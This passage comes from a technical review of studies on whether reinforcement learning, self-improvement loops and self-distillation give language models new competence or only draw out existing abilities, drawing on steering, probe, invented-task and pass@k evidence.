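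An easy control is to put a few worked examples in the starting model's prompt. In a 2026 study of reinforcement learning, Du and colleagues found that such examples raised a starting model's accuracy on GSM8K from 39.6% to 74.8%, almost matching the trained model's 76.0%. On MATH500, the examples raised accuracy only from 36.0% to 45.2%, while training raised it to 61.4%. Prompting therefore accounts for nearly all of the gain on GSM8K but only about a third of the gain on MATH500.

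### Tracking features through training

Controls on the score can't show what changed in the network. As a language model processes text, each layer produces a long list of numbers, called activations. A sparse autoencoder is a separate network that learns to rebuild each list from a few patterns in a large dictionary. The patterns are called features, and many respond to something recognisable, such as a line break or a plus sign. Researchers can steer the model by adding a feature's pattern to its activations.

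Du and colleagues trained one autoencoder on activations collected from Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct before reinforcement learning and at 12 points during it. They kept its 12,288 features fixed and measured how strongly each one responded at every stage. They used a single autoencoder because, if each checkpoint had its own, feature number 50 in one would have no connection with feature number 50 in the next.

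Only about ten features changed much, and the changes were largest near the output. The features that grew stronger responded to arithmetic operators, mathematical formatting and breaks between steps. The features that weakened responded to things and units named in the problem, and to connecting phrases. About 86% of the strengthening happened in the first 50 training steps.

To test whether these features caused the higher score, Du and colleagues added the strengthened ones to the starting model. A strict grader again required a tag or box around the answer, and a second grader ignored format.

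| Model | Correct, required format | Correct, any format | Used the required format |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 0.050 | 0.275 | 0.092 |
| Starting model with steering | 0.192 | 0.333 | 0.600 |
| After reinforcement learning | 0.175 | 0.308 | 0.533 |

Steering reproduced the whole gain under the strict grader, mainly because the model wrote its answers where that grader checks for them. Random patterns had no comparable effect, and doubling the steering strength reduced strict accuracy to zero. The published margins of error imply a test of about 120 problems, so the small differences in the middle column could be due to chance.

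This is good evidence that the formatting gain was elicitation. But Du and colleagues found the right features by comparing the starting model with its trained versions, so they showed that a small push is enough, but not that anyone could have found that push without the training.

They also checked whether newly solved problems had been out of reach before training, this time with Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B. On 29 GSM8K problems, this model's most likely answer was wrong before training and right afterwards. The starting model solved all 29 at least once in 64 attempts, and 23.5% of its individual attempts were right. Because the sample is small, up to about 10% of such problems could still be ones the starting model would fail to solve in 64 attempts.

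Longer training had a different effect. When Du and colleagues trained for 2,000 further steps at a constant learning rate, format-blind accuracy rose from 0.300 to 0.408. Better formatting can't explain that rise. The model may have gained new competence, or it may have become more reliable at producing solutions that the starting model could find in 64 attempts. The result for the 29 problems doesn't show which explanation is right, because it comes from a different model.

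Steering also failed to reproduce most of the gain from the features most closely tied to calculation. When Du and colleagues removed a small set of these features from a trained model, its GSM8K accuracy fell from 0.358 to 0.242, while removing a set of formatting features changed accuracy by only 0.008. But strengthening the calculation features in the starting model recovered only about 0.06 of the 0.34 gained in training. These features stayed active throughout the trained model's answers but faded during the starting model's. Strengthening them by a constant amount can't reproduce a computation that depends on when they are active, so the failure of steering doesn't establish that the starting model lacked the skill.

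### Probing for a better sense of error

In *RLVR Sharpens the Pencil, Not the Mind*, Bangera and Gupta (2026) asked whether reinforcement learning improves a model's internal representation of arithmetic mistakes. They used 13 checkpoints of OLMo-2-1B-Instruct, saved every 200 steps during training. They took problems the model had solved correctly and planted a mistake in an early step of each solution, for example by adding three to a number. Then they trained a probe, a simple classifier that takes the model's activations as input, to distinguish the altered solutions from the originals.

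Each probe's score is its AUROC, the chance that it rates a randomly chosen altered solution as more suspect than a randomly chosen original. Random guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect probe scores 1. When the mistake was an added three, the scores stayed between 0.798 and 0.840 across all 13 checkpoints, a range smaller than the margin of error. Scores for two other kinds of mistake were similarly flat.

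The same method did detect a change at the final answer, where a probe for distinguishing early checkpoints from late ones scored 0.93 using the model's activations. At the reasoning steps, the probe did little better than chance. Bangera and Gupta conclude that training changed what the model outputs but not how it represents errors.

The title claims more than this evidence supports. The first checkpoint had already been through 200 steps of reinforcement learning, and in the model that Du and colleagues studied, most of the strengthening was over by step 50, so the comparison would not have shown an early change. In some layers the probes scored above 0.98, which left almost no room for improvement. Probes also detect only whether information is present, so training could have taught the model to make better use of an error signal it already had.

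The behavioural changes were small too. Accuracy on a single attempt rose from 58.0% to 61.3%. With 256 attempts, the share of problems solved rose from 94.5% to 96.9%, which is three more problems out of 128. Behavioural changes this small may not require much change in the network.

### What a small change can prove

Several other findings suggest that reinforcement learning makes small or narrow changes. Training the small add-on in the Thinking Machines experiment worked as well as training the whole model. Bangera and Gupta cite work by Meng and colleagues which found that training barely changes the model's next-token probabilities at most positions but changes them greatly at a few. They also cite other work which found that the weights drift along a nearly straight line, and steering experiments by Venhoff and colleagues in which base models already contained directions for reasoning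 and post-training taught the models when to use them.

A small change can create new competence as well as elicit existing knowledge. Suppose a correct answer is 300 tokens long, and the starting model would write 297 of them almost without fail. At each of the other three positions, it chooses the right token 1% of the time, so the complete answer has a probability of about one in a million. If training raises the probability at those three positions to 0.9, the model gives the right answer about 73% of the time. Training has left 99% of the tokens alone, but it counts as creating new competence if we judge the model on 10,000 attempts or fewer, because the starting model would almost certainly have missed the answer in that many.

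The number of altered parameters is no better a guide. Qu's small models could perform two operations perfectly and still fail every problem that required both. Connecting two existing skills may take a much smaller adjustment than learning either of them. A dictionary of features could miss that adjustment entirely, because both skills would keep their old features and only the order in which they were active would change. Du and colleagues' dictionary also left about half of the variation in the activations unexplained, and a new connection could lie in that half.

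Large changes can also mislead, by suggesting new competence where there is none. A model that learns to answer in French instead of English would produce different tokens at almost every position without learning any mathematics. Measurements inside the network are most informative when combined with an intervention. If a prompt or steering pattern found without using the trained model makes the starting model solve a problem, the starting model already had the competence it needed. If no such intervention works, the evaluator still has to measure how often the starting model solves the problem, because the size of the internal change doesn't show how unlikely that model was to reach the solution.

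## Testing on tasks the starting model cannot do

The clearest evidence that training created new competence is a trained model that solves problems its starting model had almost no chance of solving. To test for this, researchers invent a kind of problem that could not have appeared in pretraining, which rules out leaked answers. They sample the starting model many times to confirm that it fails, because a few samples could miss a rare success. Then they train the model and test it on new problems. Some of these should differ from the training problems in a known way, to show whether the model learned a general method.

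Reinforcement learning can reward only the answers a model samples, so a task hard enough to prove that the loop created new competence may be too hard to train on. Researchers get around this by giving partial credit, training on easier problems or having the model practice component skills. The evaluator has to count each of these as an outside input.

### An invented programming language

*RL Grokking Recipe* (Sun, Cao and colleagues, 2025) introduces a set of such tests called DELTA. Its most unfamiliar task comes from Manufactoria, a 2010 computer game in which players design factories that sort robots by the coloured tape they carry. Sun and colleagues replaced the game's diagrams with a text-based programming language and wrote new puzzles for it. A program can remove a colour from the front of the tape and route the robot according to that colour, or add a colour to the end. The prompt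 explains the language, so the model doesn't have to guess the syntax.

The main experiment used a family of puzzles called HAS, in which a program must accept tapes that contain a given pattern, such as green, green, red, blue, blue. The experiment had 742 training problems and 100 test problems. The starting model, Qwen3-4B-Instruct, solved none of them in 128 attempts at each. By the rule of three from earlier, the 95% upper limit on its average success rate, given 12,800 failures on the test problems, is 3/12,800, or about 0.023%.

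That limit doesn't rule out occasional successes during training. Each training step sampled 16 answers to each of 48 problems, or 768 in total. A success rate of 0.023% would produce a correct program about every six steps, while a rate of one in ten million would probably produce none in 1,000 steps.

Ordinary training stalled when Sun and colleagues used GRPO with a pass/fail reward, which gave a program 1 if it passed every test case and 0 otherwise. GRPO scores each answer against the average of its group, so when every answer scores 0, the model learns nothing.

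They then rewarded each program for the fraction of test cases it passed. This reward rose for about 100 steps and levelled off, with fewer than 1% of programs passing every case, possibly because a program can pass many cases without a sound strategy. For instance, a program that rejects every tape is right whenever the tape should be rejected.

Training succeeded when it began with a partial-credit warm-up and then switched to the pass/fail reward. For about 450 steps after the switch, fewer than 1% of programs passed every case. Then the rate rose suddenly, and the trained model eventually solved 100% of the test problems. Sun and colleagues call this grokking, a term for sudden improvement after a long period of little visible progress. The model may have made more progress during those 450 steps than the score suggests. Even at a success rate of one in 10,000, training would find a complete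 solution about every 13 steps, and one of Qu's small models started improving from a rate that was probably even lower. Nemotron-14B, a larger model from a different family, showed the same sudden rise on these puzzles.

### What the partial credit supplied

The training created an ability, judged by 128 independent attempts per problem. But the partial credit supplied information that the pass/fail reward could not, because it ranked programs that all failed. If each program faced 20 test cases, its score could take 21 values and carry at most 4.4 bits, while a pass/fail result carries almost no information when nearly every program fails. Over 100 steps, such scores could supply up to about 340,000 bits, or 42 kilobytes. The scores contained no worked solutions, so the model still had to find the programs itself.

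Partial credit was not enough on PREPEND, a harder family of puzzles. The partial score rose a little and then levelled off, and no program passed every case.

The model also mastered HAS when Sun and colleagues trained it on basic puzzles and then on REGEX, a family about recognising repeated patterns, before moving to HAS. When they replaced REGEX with COMPR, a family of similar difficulty that treats the colours as binary digits and compares numbers, the model made little progress. HAS seems to have required some skill at matching patterns, which the model could develop from either partial credit or related puzzles.

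A fairer baseline would give the starting model the same per-case scores. Pass@128 draws each program independently, without using those scores. A search that kept the best partial program and had the starting model revise it might do much better. If such a search solved HAS, the training would count as elicitation under a budget that included the search.

### Where the trained skill transferred

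Sun and colleagues tested transfer on a different task, in which the model writes a program to predict the position of a ball bouncing inside a moving polygon. The starting model could already solve some of the basic problems, so this experiment provides less evidence about whether training creates new competence than the one with HAS. They trained the model for 300 steps on 6,000 basic problems of six types, using the pass/fail reward.

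The trained model solved 70–85% of new basic problems. On harder versions of the same types, it solved 50–75% at the first harder level, 15–50% at the second, and less than 10% at the hardest. It also combined skills it had practised separately. On some problems with two features, such as a moving container and gravity, it solved 60–70%, while the starting model solved almost none.

Training did not transfer to problems whose unusual starting conditions make the ball repeat a perfectly regular path, and the trained model solved almost none of them. Sun and colleagues classify these problems as needing a new kind of solution. A fully general simulator should handle these paths too, so the model had apparently learned to write programs that worked only for more typical motion.

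Combining skills was much harder in *OMEGA* (2025), a related set of mathematics problems. Reinforcement learning often raised accuracy above 69% on skills tested separately, but most of the resulting models still failed problems that required both skills. Sun and colleagues suggest that skills are easier to combine in programming because a model can join two pieces of code, whereas a mathematics problem may need a new idea to connect its parts.

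### Composing known functions

In *From f(x) and g(x) to f(g(x))*, Yuan, Chen and colleagues (2025) studied composition using 25 functions that transform a string. One removes repeated neighbouring letters, so "aab" becomes "ab", and another puts a pair of marks around every letter. The functions have names such as func_16 that don't reveal what they do.

Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct first learned the functions one at a time. It solved problems with the function's definition in the prompt, and the researchers trained it on its correct solutions with the definition removed. They then split the functions into two groups. They trained the model with reinforcement learning on problems from one group and tested it on problems from the other, so it could not succeed by memorising particular combinations of functions.

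Practising single functions raised accuracy on them to about 90%, but accuracy on chains of three or more functions stayed near zero. Practising pairs raised accuracy from 5% to about 30% on chains of three and from 1% to 15% on chains of four, although the model had never practised chains that long. Fine-tuning the model on its own correct solutions to the same pairs did little to improve accuracy on longer chains.

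The failure after single-function practice shows that composition was a separate skill. If a model applied each function correctly 90% of the time and had no extra difficulty chaining them, it would solve 0.9³, or about 73%, of the three-function problems.

The starting accuracies of 5% and 1% are above zero, so training might only have made rare successes common. To test this, Yuan and colleagues compared the models' pass@k. The starting model caught up given more attempts on problems with one or two functions, but the trained model kept a large lead on longer chains. Yuan and colleagues argue that this kind of gain doesn't show up on benchmarks full of problems the starting model can already solve, which may partly explain why Yue and colleagues found almost none.

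The skill also transferred to Countdown, a puzzle about reaching a target number, as long as the model had already learned the puzzle's basic operations. Such a model scored 35% on three-number puzzles after practising composition only on strings.

*Select and Improve* (2026) reports a conflicting result from chains of algebra problems. Reinforcement learning on chains of three to five parts brought no improvement when the model had learned only the separate skills. When earlier fine-tuning included some two-part chains, reinforcement learning extended the skill to longer ones. Both this model and Yuan and colleagues' were composition-limited in Qu's terms. One likely reason for the different results is that Yuan and colleagues' model already solved a few compositions and began practice with pairs, so it sampled enough correct combinations to learn from.

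### When practice on single steps is enough

In the experiments by Wang and colleagues, by contrast, practice on single operations was enough to make some longer chains solvable. In one of their invented systems, each element is three letters, and combining two elements means adding their letters position by position, as numbers from 0 to 25, and wrapping around after Z. Combining A, C, Z with B, B, C gives B, D, B. A longer chain repeats this operation with more elements.

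For the trained models, accuracy on whole problems closely followed the product of the accuracies on the separate steps, with correlations as high as 0.96. Once the models could do each step reliably, they could usually chain the steps. By contrast, Yuan and colleagues' model could apply single functions reliably but could not chain them. An evaluator can distinguish the two cases by comparing accuracy on whole problems with the product of the step accuracies. If the two match, the model needs more reliable steps, but if accuracy on whole problems is far lower, it probably needs practice at combining them.

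*Compositional Reasoning in Language Models under Reinforcement Learning Post-Training* (2026) recommends training on combined problems where possible. In its experiments, training on combined problems also improved the separate skills, but training on the separate skills was not always enough to solve combined problems.

### Controlling what the model saw in pretraining

Even an invented task may resemble something in a commercial model's pretraining data. *How New Reasoning Strategies Emerge in RL Post-Training* avoids this problem by pretraining a small model from scratch on data the researchers generated.

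The data consist of strings and replacement rules. If a rule expands *b* into *dff*, the model can also contract *dff* back into *b*. The model was pretrained on chains of these single replacements. In reinforcement learning, it had to contract a long string to one symbol, and the reward depended on the final symbol and a valid output format. Answers were limited to 256 tokens, which was too short to solve the harder problems one rule at a time, so the model needed shortcuts that the pretraining data did not contain. For example, if *ae* contracts to *c*, and *bc* contracts to *a*, then *bae* can contract to *a* in a single move.

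With 1,024 attempts per problem, the starting model solved 10 of the 16 easiest test problems and none of the 32 hardest. After reinforcement learning, it could reliably solve hard problems within 16 attempts. Because the rules were known, a program could check every move, and these checks showed that the model used valid shortcuts more often as training went on. After about 12,500 training iterations, shortcuts became more common than single replacements, and the model reused many of them.

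The model improved faster at first when fine-tuned on its own successful answers, but soon levelled off because it picked up many invalid shortcuts. An answer can contain an invalid move and still end on the right symbol, and fine-tuning trains the model to reproduce the whole answer, including that move. GRPO also uses failed answers, and makes a move less likely if it appears more often in them than in successful ones.

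This is strong evidence that training created new competence under the stated budget, but the budget includes the 256-token limit. With room for a few more steps, the starting model might have solved the same problems one rule at a time. The researchers got a similar result when they trained Qwen3-4B, an ordinary pretrained model, to simplify logic circuits. Within 16 attempts, the trained model found short solutions that the starting model rarely found in 1,024, and it applied its shortcuts to variables it had not practised on.

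Pretraining still affected what models could learn through reinforcement learning. When the researchers changed how often contractions were chained together in the pretraining data, different strategies emerged. *On the Interplay of Pre-Training, Mid-Training, and RL on Reasoning Language Models* (2025), another study with controlled pretraining, reports that a model could extend its reasoning to rare contexts only if pretraining had included at least a little material from them. The study also tested mid-training, a stage between pretraining and reinforcement learning. With the same total compute, mid-training followed by reinforcement learning beat reinforcement learning alone by 10.8% on the hardest unfamiliar tasks.

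### Learning longer sums without an answer key

A loop can also extend a skill without any reward. In *Self-Improving Transformers Overcome Easy-to-Hard and Length Generalization Challenges*, Lee, Schwarzschild and colleagues (2025) trained models of only 14 million parameters from scratch. One model learned addition from 2 million correct examples with numbers of up to 16 digits. The examples put the last digit first, which makes addition easier because the model can work out each carry as it writes.

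In the first round of the loop, the model answered 50,000 17-digit addition problems. The researchers added these answers to the training data without checking them, trained the model further, and moved on to 18 digits. This works because a model that has learned sums of one length can usually solve sums one digit longer. After more rounds, the model reached nearly perfect accuracy on 100-digit sums.

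Small errors can ruin the process. If the model lost 1% of its accuracy with each extra digit, its accuracy would fall to 43% after 84 rounds. In practice the damage can build up faster, because wrong answers in one round make the next round's answers worse. Lee and colleagues call this an error avalanche. The model also memorised its mistakes, becoming less likely to answer those problems correctly as training continued. When the researchers planted errors in the data, a few did little harm, but enough of them made accuracy collapse. Errors that resembled the model's own, such as missing digits, did more damage than random numbers. The model tolerated more errors after 20 rounds than after five.

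Performance on addition in the usual order at first collapsed after a few rounds. Lee and colleagues noticed that wrong answers were often too short, so they discarded any answer much shorter than the longest in its batch. With this filter, the loop started from sums of up to 10 digits and kept accuracy above 98% for sums of up to 70 digits.

Multiplication required more filtering. The researchers trained five copies of the model with different random seeds and kept an answer only if at least four agreed. For problems with a five-digit and a six-digit number, the copies were right 31% of the time on average, while the answers that passed the vote were right 93.3% of the time. Voting works because the copies tend to make different mistakes, but it can't catch a mistake that four or more of them share. With voting and the length filter together, the model progressed from five-digit to nine-digit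 multiplication.

The same approach worked for mazes. Models that had learned to find paths of up to nine steps progressed to about 30 steps when the researchers kept only answers on which three copies agreed. This vote worked about as well as checking the paths with an outside program.

The loop appears to have created a new ability to handle long problems by extending a procedure that the first examples had already taught. Lee and colleagues scored only each model's single most likely answer, so they did not measure how often the starting model would succeed in many attempts, but a 100-digit sum has far too many possible answers for lucky guessing to help.

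The loop had outside help even though nobody marked its answers. The researchers supplied the problems and chose the order of difficulty, and the length filter relied on their knowledge that harder problems have longer answers. In one set of experiments, they also used test accuracy, which requires an answer key, to decide how much to increase the difficulty each round. This cut the rounds needed to reach 10-digit multiplication from 41 to 19. The method is harder to apply to ordinary mathematics, which rarely has such a clear scale of difficulty.

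### Why the studies disagree

ProRL, a 2025 NVIDIA project, is a common counterexample to the claim that reinforcement learning only elicits existing abilities. It trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model for an unusually long time and reported that, on some tasks, the trained model succeeded every time while the starting model never did, however many answers were sampled.

Sun and colleagues point out that the evidence comes from two-dimensional puzzles made of letters, and that large, mixed training sets make it hard to tell what caused a gain. The starting model may also have failed because it misread the unfamiliar layout or answered in the wrong form, in which case some of the improvement was in reading the puzzles or formatting the answers. The gains also did not extend to every task. By Wu and colleagues' count, a later ProRL model lost more questions than it gained. NVIDIA's *Breaking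 Through Reinforcement Learning Training Limits with Scaling Rollouts in BroRL* reports that ProRL's improvement stagnated or even reversed after thousands of steps.

*On the Primacy Bias in RLVR Training* (Nguyen, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026) proposes that primacy bias, a network's tendency to keep relying on what it learned first, explains why some studies find new abilities and others find losses. The paper demonstrates the bias with a small network that recognises handwritten digits, pretrained on data in which the most common digit appeared about 16 times as often as the rarest. Reinforcement learning reduced pass@k when it started from this network, but not when it started from a random one. When training used mostly the rare digits, pass@k rose at first, then fell as the network forgot the common ones.

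They then checked how far reinforcement learning moves language models from their starting point. For a small change in parameters from θ₀ to θ, a network's output *f* on an input *x* is roughly

$$f_\theta(x) \approx f_{\theta_0}(x) + \nabla_\theta f_{\theta_0}(x) \cdot (\theta - \theta_0)$$

If this approximation still holds after training, the network has mostly adjusted how it uses its existing features and has built few new ones. Nguyen and colleagues used the Kullback–Leibler divergence to measure the gap between trained models and their approximations. It ranged from 0.04 to 0.13 for four models trained by reinforcement learning, and was 12.7 and 17.9 for two trained by supervised fine-tuning. These were published models, so the amount and type of training data may account for part of the difference.

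A model that stays this close to its starting point should improve most on problems that suit its existing features. To test this, Nguyen and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct on easy problems, hard problems or the full set from the MATH benchmark. Accuracy on the hard training problems barely improved, even when the model trained only on those. The table shows the percentage of test problems each version solved within 128 attempts.

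| Training problems | OlympiadBench | Minerva | MATH-500 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (starting model) | 68.77 | 53.91 | 94.31 |
| Full set | 67.87 | 48.83 | 93.24 |
| Hard only | 69.87 | 52.98 | 94.51 |
| Easy only | 66.38 | 49.18 | 92.47 |

Training on hard problems gave the best result of the three training sets on every benchmark, but the gains over the starting model were small. The improvement on MATH-500 was equivalent to one problem, and the score on Minerva fell.

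When Nguyen and colleagues extended the hard-only training from 512 to 2,048 steps, pass@128 kept rising on problems that the starting model had failed to solve. But overall pass@128 declined because the model was forgetting how to solve easier problems. Wang and colleagues' Llama and Gemma models similarly got worse at some single operations they had previously mastered.

Suppose a starting model can solve 95 of 100 problems within the budget. If training adds two of the remaining five but loses four of the 95, the score falls to 93 even though the model can solve two new problems. On an invented task where the starting model solves nothing, the score cannot fall, and any new success raises it. This would explain why Yue and colleagues saw coverage shrink on familiar mathematics while Sun and colleagues saw it expand on Manufactoria.

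A separate score for previously unsolved problems has its own bias. If researchers select problems that the starting model failed in all 128 attempts, some will be problems it can solve but missed by bad luck. The same model would solve a few of them in another 128 attempts without any training. Luck can't easily explain a score that keeps rising as training continues, but it can make a small gain look like a new ability. Researchers can avoid this bias by choosing the problems with one set of attempts and measuring the starting model's score with another.

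## Judging self-distillation

Self-distillation can mean two procedures. In one, a model trains on its own raw, unchecked answers. In the other, a model is given extra material in its prompt, such as a worked solution, and learns to respond the same way without that material. The first procedure brings in very little from outside, so its gains have to come from the starting model and the loop's own computation. Someone has to supply the extra material for the second, so it can bring in a lot.

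Self-distillation is older than large language models. Furlanello and colleagues reported in 2018 that an image classifier trained on the outputs of an identical network often beat its teacher. Mobahi and colleagues showed in 2020 that, in regression, repeatedly fitting a model to its own predictions makes them smoother, which can improve them without new data. In ridge regression, a standard method that penalises large coefficients, each round of fitting multiplies the size of a pattern in the data by *d*/(*d* + λ), where *d* is the pattern's strength and λ is the size of the penalty. With λ = 1, a strong pattern with *d* = 9 keeps 90% of its size after one round and 73% after three, while a weak pattern with *d* = 0.25 keeps 20% and then 0.8%. Weak patterns are often noise, so the first rounds can improve predictions, but later rounds shrink the real patterns too. A precursor of the second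 procedure is Vapnik and Vashist's 2009 work on learners that receive extra information in training but not at test time.

### Training on raw answers

In *Embarrassingly Simple Self-Distillation Improves Code Generation*, Zhang, Bai and colleagues (2026) had a model write one solution to each of about 10,000 competitive-programming problems. They ran no tests on the solutions, removed only empty answers and one-line stubs, and fine-tuned the model on the rest. The table shows the results for Qwen3-30B-Instruct on LiveCodeBench v6, a set of 131 recent programming problems with unit tests.

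| Problems and attempts | Before (%) | After (%) |
|---|---|---|
| All problems, one attempt | 42.4 | 55.3 |
| All problems, five attempts | 53.5 | 71.6 |
| Hard problems, one attempt | 18.3 | 33.6 |
| Hard problems, five attempts | 31.1 | 54.1 |

The other five models they tried also improved, by between 2.1 and 7.5 points on a single attempt.

The sampling settings are essential to the method. If a model samples at temperature 1 and discards nothing, training on the samples changes nothing on average. Writing *p*(*v*) for the probability of token *v*, the average update is

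$$\sum_v p(v)\,\nabla \log p(v) = \sum_v \nabla p(v) = \nabla 1 = 0$$

When a model trains on its own unaltered samples, each token raises its own probability in proportion to how often it appears, and these effects cancel out on average. Zhang and colleagues therefore sampled at a temperature of 1.6, which flattened the distribution, and removed unlikely tokens at every step. They kept the 20 most likely tokens, then narrowed those to the smallest set of top tokens that together held 80% of the probability. The model then learned to imitate this altered distribution.

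An obvious control is to change the starting model's sampling settings without training it. Zhang and colleagues tried a range of temperatures, and the starting model's accuracy stayed between 41.3% and 43.5%, at least 11.8 percentage points below the trained model's.

### Forks and locks

Their explanation distinguishes two kinds of position in a program. At a lock, only one token is right, such as the name of a variable the program has just defined. At a fork, several tokens would each begin a different approach, such as a loop or a recursive function. A low temperature keeps the model accurate at locks but makes it choose the most probable approach at nearly every fork. A high temperature produces more varied approaches at forks but also more errors at locks.

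Suppose a solution needs one good choice at a fork and then the right token at each of ten locks. At the fork, the model gives a probability of 0.6 to an approach that fails and 0.2 to each of two others, one of which works. At each lock, it gives 0.9 to the right token and 0.01 to each of ten stray ones. At temperature 1, it succeeds 0.2 × 0.9¹⁰ of the time, or 7%. At 0.7, it is somewhat less likely to choose the working approach but much less likely to pick a stray token, and success rises to 12.5%, which is about the highest rate possible at any temperature. At temperature 2, the model chooses the working approach 27% of the time but almost never gets through all ten locks. If training removes the stray tokens, the model always picks the right token at the locks, whatever the temperature, and at temperature 2 it succeeds 27% of the time.

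Zhang and colleagues calculated a similar effect in a toy model with a fork and three locks, where training raised the best achievable success rate from 8.32% to 13.77%. They also found signs of it in Qwen3-30B-Instruct. After training, the model assigned less probability to unlikely tokens, and raising the temperature spread its choices more widely among the likely ones.

If this explanation is right, the gain is probably elicitation. In the example, a program that dropped every token below 5% and then raised the temperature would do as well as the trained model. More generally, sampling from a model that imitates its training data perfectly would be the same as sampling from the starting model with two sets of settings in turn, first those used to write the training data and then those used in the test. Zhang and colleagues compared the trained model only with decoders that apply one temperature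 and one round of trimming. Adding a two-stage decoder as a control would take little work. If that decoder recovered most of the 12.9 points, the training would have saved some computation at test time without adding an ability.

One of the paper's experiments suggests that the explanation is incomplete. The researchers sampled training data at temperature 2 without trimming, and about 62% of the answers contained no extractable code. Some drifted into gibberish in several languages. Training on this data still raised accuracy to 48.1%. Without trimming, a model that imitated the data perfectly would differ from the starting model only in temperature, yet the starting model scored no higher than 43.5% at any temperature they tried. Either a higher temperature than they tried would have done better, or real training changes the model in a way the theory omits.

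### Why five attempts improved more than one

Sharpening a model towards the answers it already rates highly tends to help most when the model gets one attempt. Here the gain was larger with five attempts than with one, which looks odd for a loop that had no outside signal about which answers were right.

If the starting model had solved every hard problem on 18.3% of attempts, five attempts would have solved 64% of them. They solved only 31.1%, so the model solved some hard problems often and others hardly ever. Some of this unevenness must reflect real differences in difficulty. But the starting model was also sampling at a temperature of 0.7 with trimming, which encourages it to repeat the same approach. If that approach is wrong, four more attempts add little. Training that evens out the forks would then raise pass@5 by letting the model try other approaches it already knew.

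Zhang and colleagues drew ten answers per problem, too few to show whether the starting model would catch up with more attempts. A test that could settle this would tune the sampling settings for each model, with and without trimming, and then draw about 1,000 answers from each model to every hard problem. With 1,000 answers per problem, the training would count as creating an ability only if the trained model regularly solved problems that the starting model failed every time.

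The test should include very high temperatures. In *Don't Repeat Yourself* (2026), a base model's pass@100 on HumanEval+, a programming benchmark, peaked at 91.0% at a temperature of 2.6 and fell steeply near 3. Even at that peak, its correct programs were less varied in structure than those of a model fine-tuned for variety.

Self-distillation had a few outside inputs. Someone chose the 10,000 problems, and Zhang and colleagues explored temperature settings on LiveCodeBench v6 itself, so its unit tests may have influenced the recipe. On the older LiveCodeBench v5, which has 374 problems, Qwen3-30B-Instruct gained 8.5 points, compared with 12.9 on v6.

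Other researchers have had less success with unchecked answers. In *Self-Verified Distillation*, Lee and Liang (2026) trained Qwen3-4B on its own unfiltered solutions, and its LiveCodeBench scores fell below those of the starting model. The scores rose only when the model first screened the solutions. In *UniSD*, Jin, Wang and colleagues (2026) ran simple self-distillation on Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, and its average over six benchmarks fell by 0.6 points. Lee and Liang sampled at a temperature of 0.8, which sharpens forks as well as locks. That can't be the whole reason for their drop, because Llama-3.1-8B improved at the same temperature in Zhang and colleagues' tests.

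### Training on unprompted text

Alemohammad, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Not All Synthetic Data Is Yours to Learn From*, removed the problems as well. They prompted base models with only the marker that begins a text, collected about 5 million tokens of output, and trained the models on it for 40 passes.

Qwen2.5-0.5B improved in mathematics and programming, but some of the gains did not last. When it was trained on text sampled at a temperature of 1.25, its GSM8K score jumped early and then fell back towards where it began. Training on the same amount of ordinary public text produced no such gains in mathematics or programming, so extra training alone does not explain them. LLaMA-3.2-1B, trained in the same way as Qwen, did not improve in mathematics and got worse at programming. It gained a little on multiple-choice comprehension tests, but ordinary text often helped as much there.

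How much a model learned depended on which model wrote the text, and text from stronger models was not more useful. Qwen2.5-0.5B learned most from its own text, less from Qwen2.5-7B's, even less from that of the more capable Qwen3-8B, and least from LLaMA-3.2-1B's. Qwen's text was not better for every student, since LLaMA did not learn more from it than from its own. How predictable the text was to the student did not predict the result either. At a temperature of 1.25, Qwen's text and LLaMA's were about equally hard for Qwen to predict, but only Qwen's own text helped it.

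Alemohammad and colleagues call their explanation latent capability resurfacing. They propose that pretraining leaves a model with abilities it doesn't fully show, and that weak training on compatible text brings them out. They add that this training strengthens general structure, not recall of particular passages. To test the claim about recall, they used two Pythia models, whose pretraining data is public. They gave each model the first 50 tokens of each of 40,000 passages from that data and counted how many passages it continued word for word. At the higher of two learning rates, recall of ordinary text fell by about 97% in Pythia-1B and 94% in Pythia-6.9B. Recall of code fell by only about half, so the paper's headline figure of over 95% holds only for ordinary text in Pythia-1B. Pythia-6.9B also gained about 2.5 points on ARC-Challenge, a set of school science questions.

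The fall in recall is good evidence that Pythia did not improve by rehearsing memorised passages. It is weaker evidence about Qwen's gains in mathematics, because Qwen is a different model and was given different tests. The larger problem is that the hypothesis fits almost any result, since any improvement can be attributed to latent ability and any failure, such as LLaMA's in mathematics, to a lack of it. To make the claim testable, researchers could measure latent ability independently by sampling the starting model several hundred times on each problem and using its successes to predict which problems the training will make easier. Alemohammad and colleagues report no such measurement. Elicitation is still the most likely explanation, because the text contained no signal about correct answers and the gains were small and often temporary. A base model may also have become more consistent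 at answering in the expected form.

### Learning from privileged context

In the second procedure, the student writes an answer *y* to a question *x*. The teacher, which also sees the privileged context *c*, usually writes nothing. It reads the student's answer and, at every token, gives the probabilities it would have assigned to the next one. A common form of the loss is

$$L(\theta) = \mathbb{E}\left[\frac{1}{|y|}\sum_{t=1}^{|y|} \mathrm{KL}\big(p_{\bar\theta}(\cdot \mid x, c, y_{<t})\,\big\|\,p_\theta(\cdot \mid x, y_{<t})\big)\right]$$

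Here *y*₍<*t*₎ is the answer up to token *t*, and KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence. The bar over θ means that training treats the teacher as fixed and adjusts only the student. Kara and Ersoy (2026), in *The Role of Feedback Alignment in Self-Distillation*, describe the effect on a single token through its advantage:

$$A_t = \log p_\theta(y_t \mid x, c, y_{<t}) - \log p_\theta(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})$$

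If the student gave a token a probability of 0.2 and the teacher gives it 0.6, the advantage is log 3, or about 1.1, and training makes the token more likely. If the teacher gives it 0.02, the advantage is about −2.3. These per-token advantages can show which step went wrong, whereas a pass/fail reward gives every token in an answer the same credit or blame.

Three methods from early 2026 differ mainly in what they give the teacher. Self-distillation fine-tuning (SDFT), from Shenfeld and colleagues, gives it an expert's demonstration. Self-distillation policy optimisation (SDPO), from Hübotter and colleagues, gives it one of the student's successful attempts at the same problem, along with any error messages. On-policy self-distillation (OPSD), from Zhao and colleagues, gives it a reference solution.

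### Taking the context away

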